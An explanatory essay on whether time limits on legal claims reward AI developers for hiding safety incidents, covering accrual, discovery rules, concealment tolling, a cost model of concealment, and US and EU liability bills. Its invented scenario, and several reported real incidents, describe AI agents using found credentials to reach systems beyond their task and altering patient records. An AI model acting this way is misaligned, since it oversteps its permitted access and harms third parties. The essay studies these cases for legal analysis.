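# Do time limits on liability reward AI developers for concealing safety incidents?

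## Safety incidents, legal claims and time limits

A person who wants compensation for an injury must usually sue within a set number of years, and a government agency that wants to fine a company often faces a deadline too. Lawyers call these deadlines limitation periods. For American injury suits, the period is often two or three years, according to CALI's *Statutes of Limitation and Repose*, a chapter of a torts casebook.

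Time limits on legal claims are a particular concern with artificial intelligence because the developer of an AI system is often the first to learn that it has gone wrong. The only clear record of a safety incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its developer's control, may be in the developer's logs. If the limitation period runs while the developer does not disclose the incident, a person's claim may expire before they know they have it. Whether the law allows this depends on what starts the period and whether secrecy stops it.

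### An invented incident

Suppose a developer rents an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to a billing company. On 1 March 2027, while matching invoices, the agent finds a stray password, gets into the patient database of a clinic that has never dealt with the developer, and overwrites the allergy entries of 400 patients. An engineer at the developer discovers this in the logs on 12 April. Nobody outside the developer knows, and no patient has yet received the wrong drug. The clinic is fictional, but AI companies have disclosed incidents of this type. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that OpenAI said rogue agents had compromised the infrastructure of the startup Hugging Face, and that Anthropic said Claude models had hacked three companies during tests.

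Several parties could act against the developer if they had the facts. A patient who takes a drug she is allergic to could sue for the injury, but she would need to know that her record was wrong, that an AI agent had changed it, and whose agent it was. She will know only that she had a rash and that her doctor apologized. The clinic could try to recover the cost of repairing its records once it knew that the errors came from outside rather than from its own staff. The billing company has a contract with the developer and may face a claim from the clinic, so it needs to know what its rented agent did outside its assigned job.

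Investors would need to know about the incident and what the managers knew when they last reassured the market. Merken and Scarcella note that US securities rules give a publicly traded developer four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product by concealing known dangers. To do so, it would have to compare the company's public statements with its logs, which only the company has.

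### How the time limits work

A claim *accrues* when it comes into existence. Under the standard test, which the U.S. Supreme Court stated in *Gabelli v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013), this happens when the claimant has "a complete and present cause of action", meaning everything needed to go to court. The clinic's claim would accrue on 1 March 2027, when the entries changed. A patient's claim would accrue on the day she takes the wrong drug, which might be a year later.

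The *limitation period* normally runs from accrual. If it is two years, the clinic's claim expires at the start of March 2029, and a suit filed even a day late fails, however strong it is.

Under a *discovery rule*, the period starts only when the claimant knows, or with reasonable care would have known, of the harm and its cause. If the clinic audits its database in June 2030 and learns what happened, its two-year period ends in June 2032. Courts and legislatures differ over how much the claimant has to know before the period starts, which can determine whether a claim is in time.

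*Concealment tolling* pauses or delays the limitation period because the defendant hid the facts. A footnote in *Gabelli* distinguishes it from the discovery rule, which determines when a claim accrues. Tolling responds to steps the defendant took, beyond the original wrong, to hide that wrong from the claimant. A developer that edits its logs after 12 April has taken such a step.

A *final cut-off* ends the right to sue after a fixed number of years, regardless of what the victim knew. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, the cut-off generally comes ten years after the product went on the market or into service (Product Law Perspective, 2026). For injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge, it comes after 25 years, according to a European Parliament summary. If the developer released its agent in January 2027, a patient who had an immediate reaction but never learned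 the cause would generally lose her right to compensation in January 2037.

A *civil penalty* is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, unlike damages, which go to a victim. If a law required the developer to report the incident by the end of April and it did not, an agency could seek a penalty even if no patient was harmed. The general federal time limit for such actions is five years, and in *Gabelli* the Court refused to delay its start until the agency discovered the violation.

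### Why claims expire

English law had time limits on land claims by 1236 and on ordinary suits from 1623. In *Nullum Tempus* (2006), Mack sorts the modern reasons for them into protecting defendants, relieving courts, and pressing claimants to sue promptly. Defendants need protection partly because memories fade, witnesses die and files disappear, and partly because they can't plan without knowing when an old risk has ended. American judges have taken this last point quite far, with the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gabelli* repeating an earlier remark that "even wrongdoers are entitled to assume that their sins may be forgotten".

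These reasons for time limits apply unevenly to a concealed incident. The concern about lost evidence is that a late claim will surprise the defendant, but a developer that has held the logs since April 2027 can hardly complain of surprise in 2031, and it is the clinic that lacks evidence. The case for promptness applies even less, since nobody can sue promptly over something they have never heard of. The case for certainty still holds, because an end date helps the developer, its insurers and anyone who later buys the company to plan, even if somebody kept a secret in 2027.

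Mack argues that American law has already moved some way in this direction. The discovery rule, which courts adopted for hidden injuries, protects defendants against old claims only if the claimant knew, or had reason to know, about the harm. Legislatures responded with final cut-offs, first for claims against builders and architects in the 1950s and later for claims against product makers in 29 states, and the justification for these cut-offs is almost entirely the need for certainty.

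A general rule, however, also has to cover defendants who never knew about the incident. If no engineer ever opened the logs, the developer deleted them on its normal schedule, and the clinic sues in 2040, after the whole team has left, all the traditional reasons for a time limit apply in full. A court may also find it hard to tell this developer from one that knew and kept quiet.

### Four situations

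What a developer can gain from silence varies a great deal with who has suffered harm and what they know about it.

In the first case, that of a *known victim*, the clinic spots the altered entries within a week and traces them to the agent. Its claim has accrued, the limitation period is running, and its lawyers have noted the deadline. The developer might still withhold useful details, such as an earlier episode of the same kind, but it cannot count on the clinic missing the deadline.

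Secrecy can help a developer most against *victims who do not know the cause* of their harm. The clinic finds wrong entries and blames the receptionist, or a patient has a reaction and blames bad luck. How much secrecy helps depends on the exact wording of the time limit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of computer intrusion to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, and it defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data. The clinic's wrong entries seem to fit that definition.

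But in *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the two-year period started when the plaintiff learned that something had impaired her account, whether or not she knew exactly what had happened. Chantay Sewell discovered in August 2011 that she was locked out of her AOL email. She first sued a former boyfriend's wife, settled, and then sued the man himself in January 2014. Her email claim was too late, but her claim over a Facebook account survived because she discovered that lockout only in February 2012. The judges conceded that the rule "may have troubling consequences", since tracing a hacker can easily take more than two years. Under this rule, the period in the clinic case would probably start when staff notice the bad entries, even if they suspect the wrong culprit.

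A victim who has noticed nothing has a better chance of suing in time. In *Acrison, Inc. v. Rainone* (2023), a non-precedential Third Circuit ruling, a company alleged secret intrusions in 2018 and 2019. The judges counted the time limit from March 2020, when the company began to detect clues, and let the suit go ahead at that early stage. The clinic would face another obstacle because this statute is aimed at intentional access, and the developer would reply that it never intended its agent to go near the clinic.

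The European directive requires more knowledge before time starts to run. According to Product Law Perspective, its three-year period begins when the injured person knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the responsible business. The patient who reasonably blamed bad luck therefore keeps her claim until the final cut-off. The clinic may have no claim under the directive, because the directive covers corruption of only certain non-professional data, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*, a vendor's guide.

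Now suppose that the clinic's nightly backup restores the right entries before anyone reads the wrong ones, at no cost to anybody. This is a *near miss*, a safety incident that harmed no one but could have. The AI Incident Database covers "near harm" events as well as actual harm (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), but the law of negligence mostly ignores them. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) explains that the tort is incomplete until somebody suffers actual damage. It gives the example of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He sued while still healthy, for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups, and the Supreme Court rejected both claims.

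The same principle applies to time limits. In an Iowa case reprinted by CALI, Diane Perkins, who worked at a retirement facility, was exposed to blood carrying hepatitis C in 1990, and doctors diagnosed the disease in 1996. An official had started her two-year time limit on the day of the accident. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed, because on that day she had been exposed but not yet injured. A near miss therefore usually produces no damages claim, and a developer that hides one has no limitation period to wait out.

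Some courts make an exception if the danger caused a different harm, typically emotional distress or economic loss, so a clinic that paid for an investigation might try to sue. Adar and Perry would go further and let people sue over unreasonable risk itself. If a legislature adopted their proposal, claims over near misses would accrue, and presumably they would start to expire as well.

The developer still has reasons to hide a near miss. News of it could bring bad publicity or stricter regulation. If the same fault kills a hospital patient in 2028, the April 2027 log entry would also help the family prove in court that the developer knew of the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies in other fields bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance and argues there is no reason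 to think AI will be immune. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is not yet based on observations of AI developers.

A *breach of a duty to report* can occur even if no one is harmed. Where a law requires a report, missing the deadline is itself a violation, and the time limit for seeking a penalty depends on that violation rather than on any injury. In the invented incident, it is hard to find a duty that applies. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states have data-breach laws, but these concern the exposure of personal information. The agent altered records, and lawyers could argue over whether it also exposed them.

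California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among such incidents the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Four hundred wrong allergy entries probably do not qualify until one of them injures someone. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property, so whether the entries qualify there could depend largely on whether a clinic's data counts as property.

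One event can fall into several of these situations at once. On 12 April 2027, the clinic has been harmed without knowing it, but the patients have so far had only a near miss. If one of them takes the wrong drug in 2028, her claim accrues then.

### Not knowing, staying silent and actively hiding

If nobody had read the logs, the developer would not have known about the incident and so would not have been concealing it. England's Limitation Act explicitly requires intent, postponing the start of the time limit where the defendant "deliberately concealed" a relevant fact. The UK Supreme Court settled the meaning of that phrase in *Canada Square Operations Ltd v Potter* (2023). A lender had sold Mrs Potter an insurance policy in 2006 without telling her that over 95% of the premium was its own commission. She learned of the commission in 2018, long after the ordinary six-year limit had expired,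 but still won her case.

The court held that a defendant deliberately conceals a fact only if it considered telling the claimant and decided not to. Recklessness is not enough. This gives a developer some reason not to look too closely at its own logs, although a court might treat a refusal to look as wilful blindness. A discovery rule does not have this weakness, because it depends on what the clinic knows.

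The developer knows from 12 April, but suppose it tells no one. In England that silence counts as concealment even if the developer had no duty to speak. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that most wrongdoers have no legal duty to confess, so a rule that applied only where such a duty existed would rarely help anyone. It also saw no unfairness to the defendant, who can start the limitation period at any time by disclosing the fact.

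Some American states take nearly the opposite view. In *Christine Tebo v Jasubhai Desai* (2000), a Michigan appeals court held that neither silence nor a denial of wrongdoing amounts to fraudulent concealment unless the defendant is the claimant's fiduciary, someone with a special duty of loyalty such as a trustee. An appeals ruling published by the Arkansas Judiciary likewise requires "some positive act of fraud" where the defendant had no duty to speak. Michigan makes an exception when the original wrong was itself a fraud (*Saviro Intl Co Anstalt v Cadillac Gage Textron Inc*, 1998), but a straying agent's conduct is not obviously fraud. The clinic has no relationship with the developer, so the developer's silence would not by itself keep the clinic's claim alive in Michigan, as it would in England.

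Active hiding is the easiest case for tolling. Doctoring logs, or sending the clinic a false report that blames its own staff, is the kind of conduct that both English and American courts treat as concealment. But under the general rule in *Saviro*, the claimant must set out the misleading acts in the complaint and show that the defendant designed them to prevent discovery. The clinic cannot do that until it finds out about the doctored logs.

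## The argument that a time limit makes concealment pay

If the developer's managers know in April 2027 that the clinic's claim will lapse in a few years, the deadline gives them a reason to say nothing. This argument has five premises:

1. Disclosing an incident costs the developer money now.
2. An incident that the developer hides may stay hidden.
3. The limitation period runs in the meantime.
4. Once the period ends, the developer pays nothing.
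5. The developer weighs these costs and takes the cheaper course.

If all five are true, a shorter period makes silence pay better.

### How far the premises hold

Disclosure does cost money immediately. The clinic would call its lawyers, the billing company might cancel its contract, and regulators would ask questions. Apart from any legal consequences, disclosure may also help an AI developer's competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it, so a warning also hints to a competitor how far the laboratory's research has got. The competitor may then bring forward its next investment. In the model, this response hurts advanced laboratories more, so they withhold reports more often. A developer that discloses after the limitation period ends could still help its competitors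 this way, though the effect probably fades as they catch up.

Disclosure can also save money. The law firm Allen Matkins describes a view that companies reduce their risk by disclosing early, because this shortens the period for which investors can claim losses and starts the time limit for suing. Others reply that the disclosure itself invites lawsuits over its wording. Under a two-year discovery rule, if a developer told the clinic everything in April 2027, the clinic's time to sue would run out in April 2029. If the developer stayed silent, it could remain open to the claim for much longer.

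Nobody has measured how long AI developers' secrets last, but economists have tried to do so for other corporate wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface. The results suggest that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light.

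Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, reviewed other yearly estimates and found a range of 10% to 23% for the United States and Europe. They estimated 18% to 31% for Peru.

The true rates are probably lower, because a cartel that nobody catches never enters the data. Bryant and Eckard's method infers the detection rate from how long the known cartels lasted, so if the authorities catch short-lived cartels and miss durable ones, the method overestimates that rate. An AI incident could be harder to discover than a cartel, because a cartel's customers see its prices and its members can inform on each other in exchange for leniency. But engineers change jobs and talk, and the same fault may show up again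 where more people notice it.

The argument is most vulnerable in its premise that the period runs during the silence, which is a question of law. The premise holds for the general limit on federal penalties and usually for mere silence in Michigan, but it fails for deliberate silence in England and wherever else concealment tolls the period.

The developer can also still lose money after the deadline. The clinic's claim from March 2027 may have expired, but a patient who takes the wrong drug in 2030 has a new claim with its own period, and customers who learn of the incident in 2035 can still leave. The deadline doesn't matter for most near misses, because they create no damages claim.

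Finally, the argument works only if somebody at the developer weighs the benefits of concealment against the risks, a calculation economists have reconstructed for DuPont's releases of a toxic chemical. Companies do not always work like this. The engineer may never tell a lawyer about the incident, and managers may keep quiet out of embarrassment without looking up any deadline. Those who do calculate may consider their own interests rather than the company's. A manager who expects to leave in three years has little reason to care about a lawsuit in year six, whether or not the law would allow it.

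### What concealment costs

A simple model shows how much the deadline matters to a developer that does calculate. L is the total cost of disclosing the incident today. The detection rate, h, is the yearly rate at which a hidden incident comes to light without the developer's help. If the incident comes to light before the claims expire at T years, the developer pays m × L, where m is the concealment multiplier. If m is 1, the developer pays nothing extra for having hidden the incident. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the developer marks down future payments. The model assumes no concealment tolling.

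For an incident with L = $100 million, h = 0.10, r = 0.08, m = 1 and a four-year limit, the first year adds $9.2 million to the expected cost of hiding it. The chance of discovery that year is a little under 10%, and a payment made that soon is worth almost its full amount today. The second year adds only $7.6 million, because the incident may already have come to light and any payment is further away. The third and fourth years add $6.4 million and $5.3 million, and then the claims expire. The expected cost of hiding the incident is therefore $28.5 million, compared with $100 million for disclosing it.

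The general formula does the same sum continuously. The expected cost starts at a rate of h × m × L, here $10 million a year. It shrinks at the rate h, because the secret may already be out, and at the rate r, because later payments matter less, so together it shrinks at h + r. If such a stream of costs went on for ever, its value today would be the starting rate divided by the rate of shrinkage, or $10 million divided by 0.18. The deadline removes everything after year T, which is a fraction e^(−(h + r)T) of that value. The result is:

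Cost of concealing = m × L × h/(h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)T))

| Time limit | Cost of concealing (m = 1) | Saving compared with disclosing | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $28.5 million | $71.5 million | 3.5 |
| 10 years | $46.4 million | $53.6 million | 2.2 |
| None | $55.6 million | $44.4 million | 1.8 |

A four-year limit roughly halves the cost of hiding an incident, compared with no limit. But hiding is cheaper than disclosing in every row, even the one with no limit. There the developer saves $44.4 million, because discovery takes ten years on average and money paid that late costs less in today's terms. The four-year limit adds another $27.1 million, a little over a third of the total saving, so abolishing the limit alone would leave most of the incentive to hide in place.

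The last column shows the multiplier at which hiding and disclosing cost the same. It is related to an old rule that if the authorities catch half of all wrongdoers, the penalty should double. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) traces this rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. With a four-year limit, about 33% of hidden incidents come to light in time, which suggests a multiplier of about 3, and discounting raises it to 3.5. Hylton and Miceli warn that the rule does not carry over to civil damages, where the right multiplier also depends on how many lawsuits it brings in. This developer is indifferent at 3.5, but a court might have good reasons to choose another multiplier.

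The deadline also gives a developer that has already hidden an incident more reason to keep hiding it as time passes. Under a four-year limit, a developer that has stayed silent for three years faces a remaining expected cost of $9.2 million if it continues to hide the incident, while disclosing would still cost $100 million. Without a limit, the expected cost of continuing to hide stays at $55.6 million however long the developer has waited.

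### What happens when the assumptions change

The calculation assumes that the detection rate is constant, that the developer cares only about expected cost, and that L includes any loss of reputation.

A constant detection rate means that a secret is as likely to come out in its tenth year as in its first. Galano and García Oré test this assumption for cartels, since the rate could also rise or fall as the secret ages. Suppose that h is 0.20 for the first two years, while everyone who worked on the agent remembers the incident, and 0.05 afterwards. A four-year limit then reduces the cost of hiding from $52.6 million to $35.7 million, which saves the developer about $17 million. If h is instead 0.05 for the first two years and 0.20 afterwards, perhaps because staff start to leave and talk, the cost falls from $63.9 million to $32.4 million, so the limit saves the developer nearly twice as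 much when secrets tend to come out late.

The level of h is also a guess. At 0.25, the midpoint of the Peruvian estimate, hiding costs $55.5 million with a four-year limit and $75.8 million without one, so it still pays. The model may also overstate the developer's cost of hiding, because it assumes every hidden incident is eventually discovered. If only a third ever were, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for fraud, hiding would cost about $18.5 million even with no limit.

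Disclosure is more attractive to a risk-averse developer, which would pay to avoid the risk of a $100 million bill. A start-up may find concealment more attractive because it cannot pay a bill that arrives after it has closed. A 5% yearly chance of closing has the same effect as adding 0.05 to the discount rate, and lowers the cost of concealment to $26.2 million with a four-year limit and $43.5 million without one.

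Reputation matters more for the argument about time limits. If $40 million of the $100 million is lost business, the developer can still lose it when a newspaper finds the story in year six. The time limit applies only to the remaining $60 million. This raises the cost of hiding under a four-year limit from $28.5 million to $39.3 million. Customers may also punish the cover-up itself, but this extra loss would have to reach about $109 million before disclosure was cheaper.

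### Economic models of limitation periods

Most economists who have studied limitation periods focus on the savings they bring. *Statutes of limitations for accident cases* (Baker and Miceli, 2000) describes a trade-off in which a shorter period weakens injurers' reason to take care, because it exposes them to less liability, but avoids some expensive litigation, including cases that courts would have decided wrongly. Baker and Miceli tested their model on American time limits from 1916, using data from the 1910 census. They chose such early years to reduce the influence of old rules that states had kept out of habit, and the model explained the differences between states reasonably well.

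Time plays a larger role in Miceli (2000), *Deterrence, litigation costs, and the statute of limitations for tort suits*. Lando (2010), in *Why are Sales Law Remedies of Limited Duration?*, explains that the theory depends on injurers discounting future litigation costs. A possible lawsuit in 20 years does little to make a manufacturer careful today, but somebody will still have to pay for the trial, so after a certain point the extra care is not worth the cost of the extra litigation.

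Listokin (2002), in *Efficient Time Bars?*, similarly argues that potential offenders tend to discount the future more heavily than society does. A punishment long after the offence therefore deters very little crime, though it may still cost the state a great deal.

The trade-off that Baker and Miceli describe does not involve concealment, and Listokin's argument concerns the delay before punishment, regardless of who caused it. In Lando's own model, sellers have nothing to conceal because they do not know which individual items are defective. The model deals with sales of goods, where a longer liability period encourages sellers to make durable products but leads to more inspections and disputes. A Danish survey on the extension of the mandatory period in 2002 indicated that the length of the period affects both sellers' incentives and the number of claims.

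This gap matters because the defendant can control the delay. Miceli and Listokin treat discounting as a reason to bar old claims, but a developer can make a claim old by concealing the incident, and then benefit from the discount.

The example above suggests that late liability matters. At a discount rate of 8%, almost half of the expected cost of hiding an incident without a time limit comes from the years after the fourth. Listokin's point is stronger if the developer is very impatient. At a discount rate of 30%, hiding costs about $20 million with a four-year limit and $25 million without one, and the developer would hide the incident in either case.

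Research on tax evasion is closer to the problem, because evaders are hiding something by definition. *Statute of Limitations for Tax Evasion* (Pavel, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) modelled a taxpayer whom inspectors can audit for past years, and tested limits of zero, one, three and six periods in a laboratory experiment. As the model had predicted, longer limits increased compliance, because each year's evasion stayed open to inspection for longer. The data also suggested that a three-year limit best balanced compliance against administrative cost.

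The experiment is good evidence that people with something to hide respond to how long they remain exposed, at least when they are told the rules clearly. But a taxpayer decides whether to cheat, while a developer decides whether to report an incident that it may never have intended and that no routine audit would find.

### Disclosure under the threat of a lawsuit

Accounting and finance researchers have modelled concealment directly, usually without a limitation period. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) has the model most similar to the formula above. It gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies the company had concealed.

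In the model, a manager learns privately that the firm's assets have lost their value. Outside news may reveal the loss, at a constant rate, and a firm that has kept quiet then faces an expected penalty. The rate corresponds to h and the penalty to m × L, so silence costs the firm an expected h × m × L a year, or $10 million in the example above. The manager compares this cost with the benefit of an inflated share price.

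A heavy penalty does not always guarantee prompt disclosure, because the gain from silence depends on what investors expect. If they were certain that a manager with bad news would reveal it immediately, they would treat silence as good news and bid up the shares. The manager would then gain by staying silent. Unless the running cost of silence exceeds any possible gain from a high share price, the manager in equilibrium discloses only some of the time, and investors remain a little suspicious.

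Heavier penalties make disclosure more likely. As the detection rate rises, voluntary disclosure first falls and then increases. The same reasoning could apply to customers of AI developers, because the more they trust developers to disclose incidents, the more likely they are to assume that a year without disclosures was safe.

Marinovic and Varas also consider a case with an end date, in which a drug company with a patent learns that its product may cause heart attacks. The company stays silent at first but becomes more likely to disclose as the patent nears expiry, because it has less profit left to protect. They predict that a longer patent leads to a longer silence, and note that nobody has tested this. A limitation period has the opposite effect. The expected legal cost of staying silent falls as the deadline approaches, so the developer has a strong reason to wait until it has passed.

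Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that the seller of an asset may disclose less when damages for withholding information increase or when the seller becomes more likely to be caught. This happens because the damages go to the buyers. Since buyers expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, they will pay more for an asset when the seller is silent. The higher price tempts more sellers to stay silent.

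An earlier draft, Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the algebra. Suppose silence leads the buyer to overpay, the seller is caught with probability q, and damages are β times the overpayment. The seller then expects to keep a fraction 1 − qβ of the overpayment. As long as qβ is less than 1, silence is profitable and the threat of damages does not change the seller's decision. This condition gives the earlier break-even multiplier, without the discounting.

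The insurance effect, in which buyers pay too much because they expect compensation, depends on the victim also being the buyer. The clinic bought nothing from the developer, so the effect cannot apply to its claim. The billing company and investors could have overpaid for this reason, so Dye's result may apply to their claims.

Later models narrow the result. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) weighed the insurance effect against a deterrence effect and found that lower litigation risk leads firms to disclose less very bad news but more mildly bad news. A serious safety incident is presumably very bad news, so weaker liability would make a developer less likely to disclose it.

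Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, modelled managers who receive information at random times between compulsory reports, and concluded that Dye's result need not hold over time. As damages rise, managers may switch from disclosing selectively to disclosing everything. They switch earlier if the law also sets a higher threshold for what is important enough to disclose.

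There is some evidence that litigation risk encourages disclosure. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, as described by the American Accounting Association, examined companies before and after a court decision reduced their exposure to investor lawsuits. Companies with more of their shares traded on foreign exchanges cut back their management forecasts the most. A forecast of next quarter's profits is very different from a report about a rogue agent, but the finding fits the view that companies volunteer less information when they face less risk of being sued.

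### Late disclosure and missing records

One objection to the argument is that a time limit may eventually lead the developer to disclose the incident. While the clinic can still sue, every admission is expensive for the developer. Once the clinic's claim has expired, the developer could publish what happened, and other developers could learn from it. If there were no time limit and no extra penalty for hiding an incident, the developer in the model would never volunteer anything.

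This is possible, but the incentive is weak. In the example with $40 million of lost business, the developer would still lose that money if it confessed after year four, but its expected loss would be only $22.2 million if it stayed silent. It would therefore need another reason to speak, such as an employee's conscience or a wish for scientific credit. AI also changes so quickly that a report published four years late may describe a system nobody uses any more.

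A more serious objection is that liability with no time limit may discourage developers from looking for problems or recording them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers and policyholders worried about liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, which stifles learning within the organisation.

Lee shows in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that strict liability for harm nobody could have foreseen can give a seller a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices. It can also give the seller a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

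The model supports this concern about records. Removing the time limit makes hiding an incident more expensive, but it also increases the developer's gain from keeping poor records. If poor record-keeping reduces the detection rate from 0.10 to 0.02, the expected cost of a hidden incident under a four-year limit falls from $28.5 million to $6.6 million, saving the developer $21.9 million. With no limit, the cost falls from $55.6 million to $20 million, a saving of $35.6 million.

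Developers do have other reasons to keep logs, since engineers who cannot see what an agent did will struggle to stop it from doing the same thing again. Developers are probably more tempted not to keep documents that their engineers don't need, such as a candid internal report on who was at fault.

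## When the limitation period starts and when concealment stops it

The four-year limit in the $100 million example runs from the day of the incident, and nothing the developer does can lengthen it. Some time limits on damages claims work like that. Others start only when the victim learns what happened, or stop running while the defendant hides it, so a developer gains much less by trying to wait for them to expire.

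### The act, the injury or the discovery

A limitation period can start with the defendant's act, with the injury, or with the victim's discovery of the injury and its cause. In the clinic's case these may be years apart. The agent changed the allergy entries on 1 March 2027. Suppose the developer keeps quiet, one patient takes the wrong drug in March 2028, and another does so in May 2029. In June 2030 the clinic's audit reveals the cause, and the clinic tells both patients. With a two-year period, the claims would expire as follows:

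| Period runs from | Clinic | Patient hurt in March 2028 | Patient hurt in May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | March 2029 | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| The injury | March 2029 | March 2030 | May 2031 |
| Discovery of injury and cause | June 2032 | June 2032 | June 2032 |

Only the discovery rule gives all three claimants time to sue. If the period runs from the act, the second patient's claim expires two months before she takes the drug. If it runs from the injury, she has time to sue, but the first patient's claim still expires three months before the audit. The clinic gains no time either, because its records were damaged at the moment the agent changed them.

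American federal courts do not assume a discovery rule if Congress has not written one. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Clock Start Ticking* (2020) explains this through the Supreme Court case *Rotkiske v. Klemm*. A debt collector sued a man over a credit card debt in 2009, allegedly served the papers on the wrong person, and won by default. The man found out in 2014 and sued the following year, under a law that gave him one year from the date of the violation. The Court held that he was too late, although the year had ended long before he knew of the violation. If a statute does not specify a starting point, courts presume that the period starts at the violation. Drafters of an AI liability law who want it to start at discovery would therefore need to say so in the statute.

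The drafter also has to decide what the claimant must discover before the period starts. The period for Chantay Sewell's claim over her email started when she found herself locked out. If the claimant must also know the cause, the period doesn't start while a patient blames her harm on bad luck. If she must also know who was responsible, it doesn't start until she can find out whose AI agent altered her record, even if she already knows that an agent did it. A developer can't use up the period by hiding a fact that the claimant must know before it starts.

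### Time limits in American AI bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Section 303 would give claimants four years from when they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The patient who had a reaction in March 2028 and learned the reason in June 2030 could sue until June 2034.

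Section 303 does not mention the defendant's identity. "Cause" might mean only that an AI agent altered the record, in which case the four years could run while nobody outside the developer knew whom to sue. The bill partly addresses this by pausing the period from the filing of a complaint against "a developer or deployer" until final judgment. A patient who could identify the billing company might sue it first and use that case to find out whose agent it had rented. This would work only if she knew at least one company to sue and a court accepted that a suit against one company pauses the period against another.

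The clinic probably could not sue under the bill. Section 301 lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue. It does not list companies, although the bill counts financial injury as harm and defines a "person" to include companies. A clinic that operates as a company would have to rely on state law.

The bill also has no rule on concealment. It pauses the period only for a pending complaint or a legal disability, which covers children and people who cannot understand or make decisions about their legal rights. A patient who was six at the time of the incident would have until she was 22. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has suggested judges should not add exceptions when Congress has listed particular ones. A developer would use that point against a victim who asked for more time because of concealment. She could answer that courts presume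 most federal time limits allow *equitable tolling*, which pauses the period for a diligent claimant if an extraordinary circumstance kept her from suing.

This argument would hardly matter for most hidden incidents, because a person using reasonable care cannot discover what the developer has successfully hidden. It would matter, though, to a victim who knew of the harm and its cause but not the developer's name.

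Two other provisions of the AI LEAD Act would give developers less reason to wait for time limits to expire. One would bar them from using contracts or terms of use to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, which might rule out a clause that gave customers six months to complain. The other would apply the Act to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier, so a developer that had waited until a state's two-year period expired might face a new federal claim over the same incident.

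Senator Marsha Blackburn has put the same time limit into a much larger draft bill, known as the Trump America AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described a draft of nearly 300 pages, which she had not yet introduced in March 2026. The bill's formal title is *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. Its section 733 has the same wording as Durbin and Hawley's section 303, including the two grounds for a pause and the gap over identity.

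Both drafts override state law only where it conflicts with the federal rules, but the Durbin–Hawley draft adds a sentence protecting stronger state safeguards, and the matching section of Blackburn's draft omits that sentence. If a state gave plaintiffs more time to sue when a developer concealed an AI incident, that rule would be less likely to be overridden under the Durbin–Hawley draft.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but it has no limitation clause. A state that adopted it would apply its existing time limits for product claims and any discovery rule or concealment tolling it already had. The same bill could therefore give the patient until 2032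 to sue in one state and until 2030 in another. A legislature worried about hidden incidents would have to add its own limitation clause.

### The European three-year period

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, sets a three-year period in Article 16. The period starts only once the injured person knows, or reasonably ought to know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a business that can be held liable. Suppose the audit in June 2030 shows the patient that an AI agent altered her record, but the billing company does not name the developer until January 2031. Her three years would start in January 2031 if she could not reasonably have learned the name sooner. Unlike section 303, Article 16 gives the developer no advantage from concealing only its name.

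The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An agent released in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1985 directive, even if it does not go wrong until 2028. The original text had 9 December, which left products released that day under neither directive, and the EU published a correction in May 2026.

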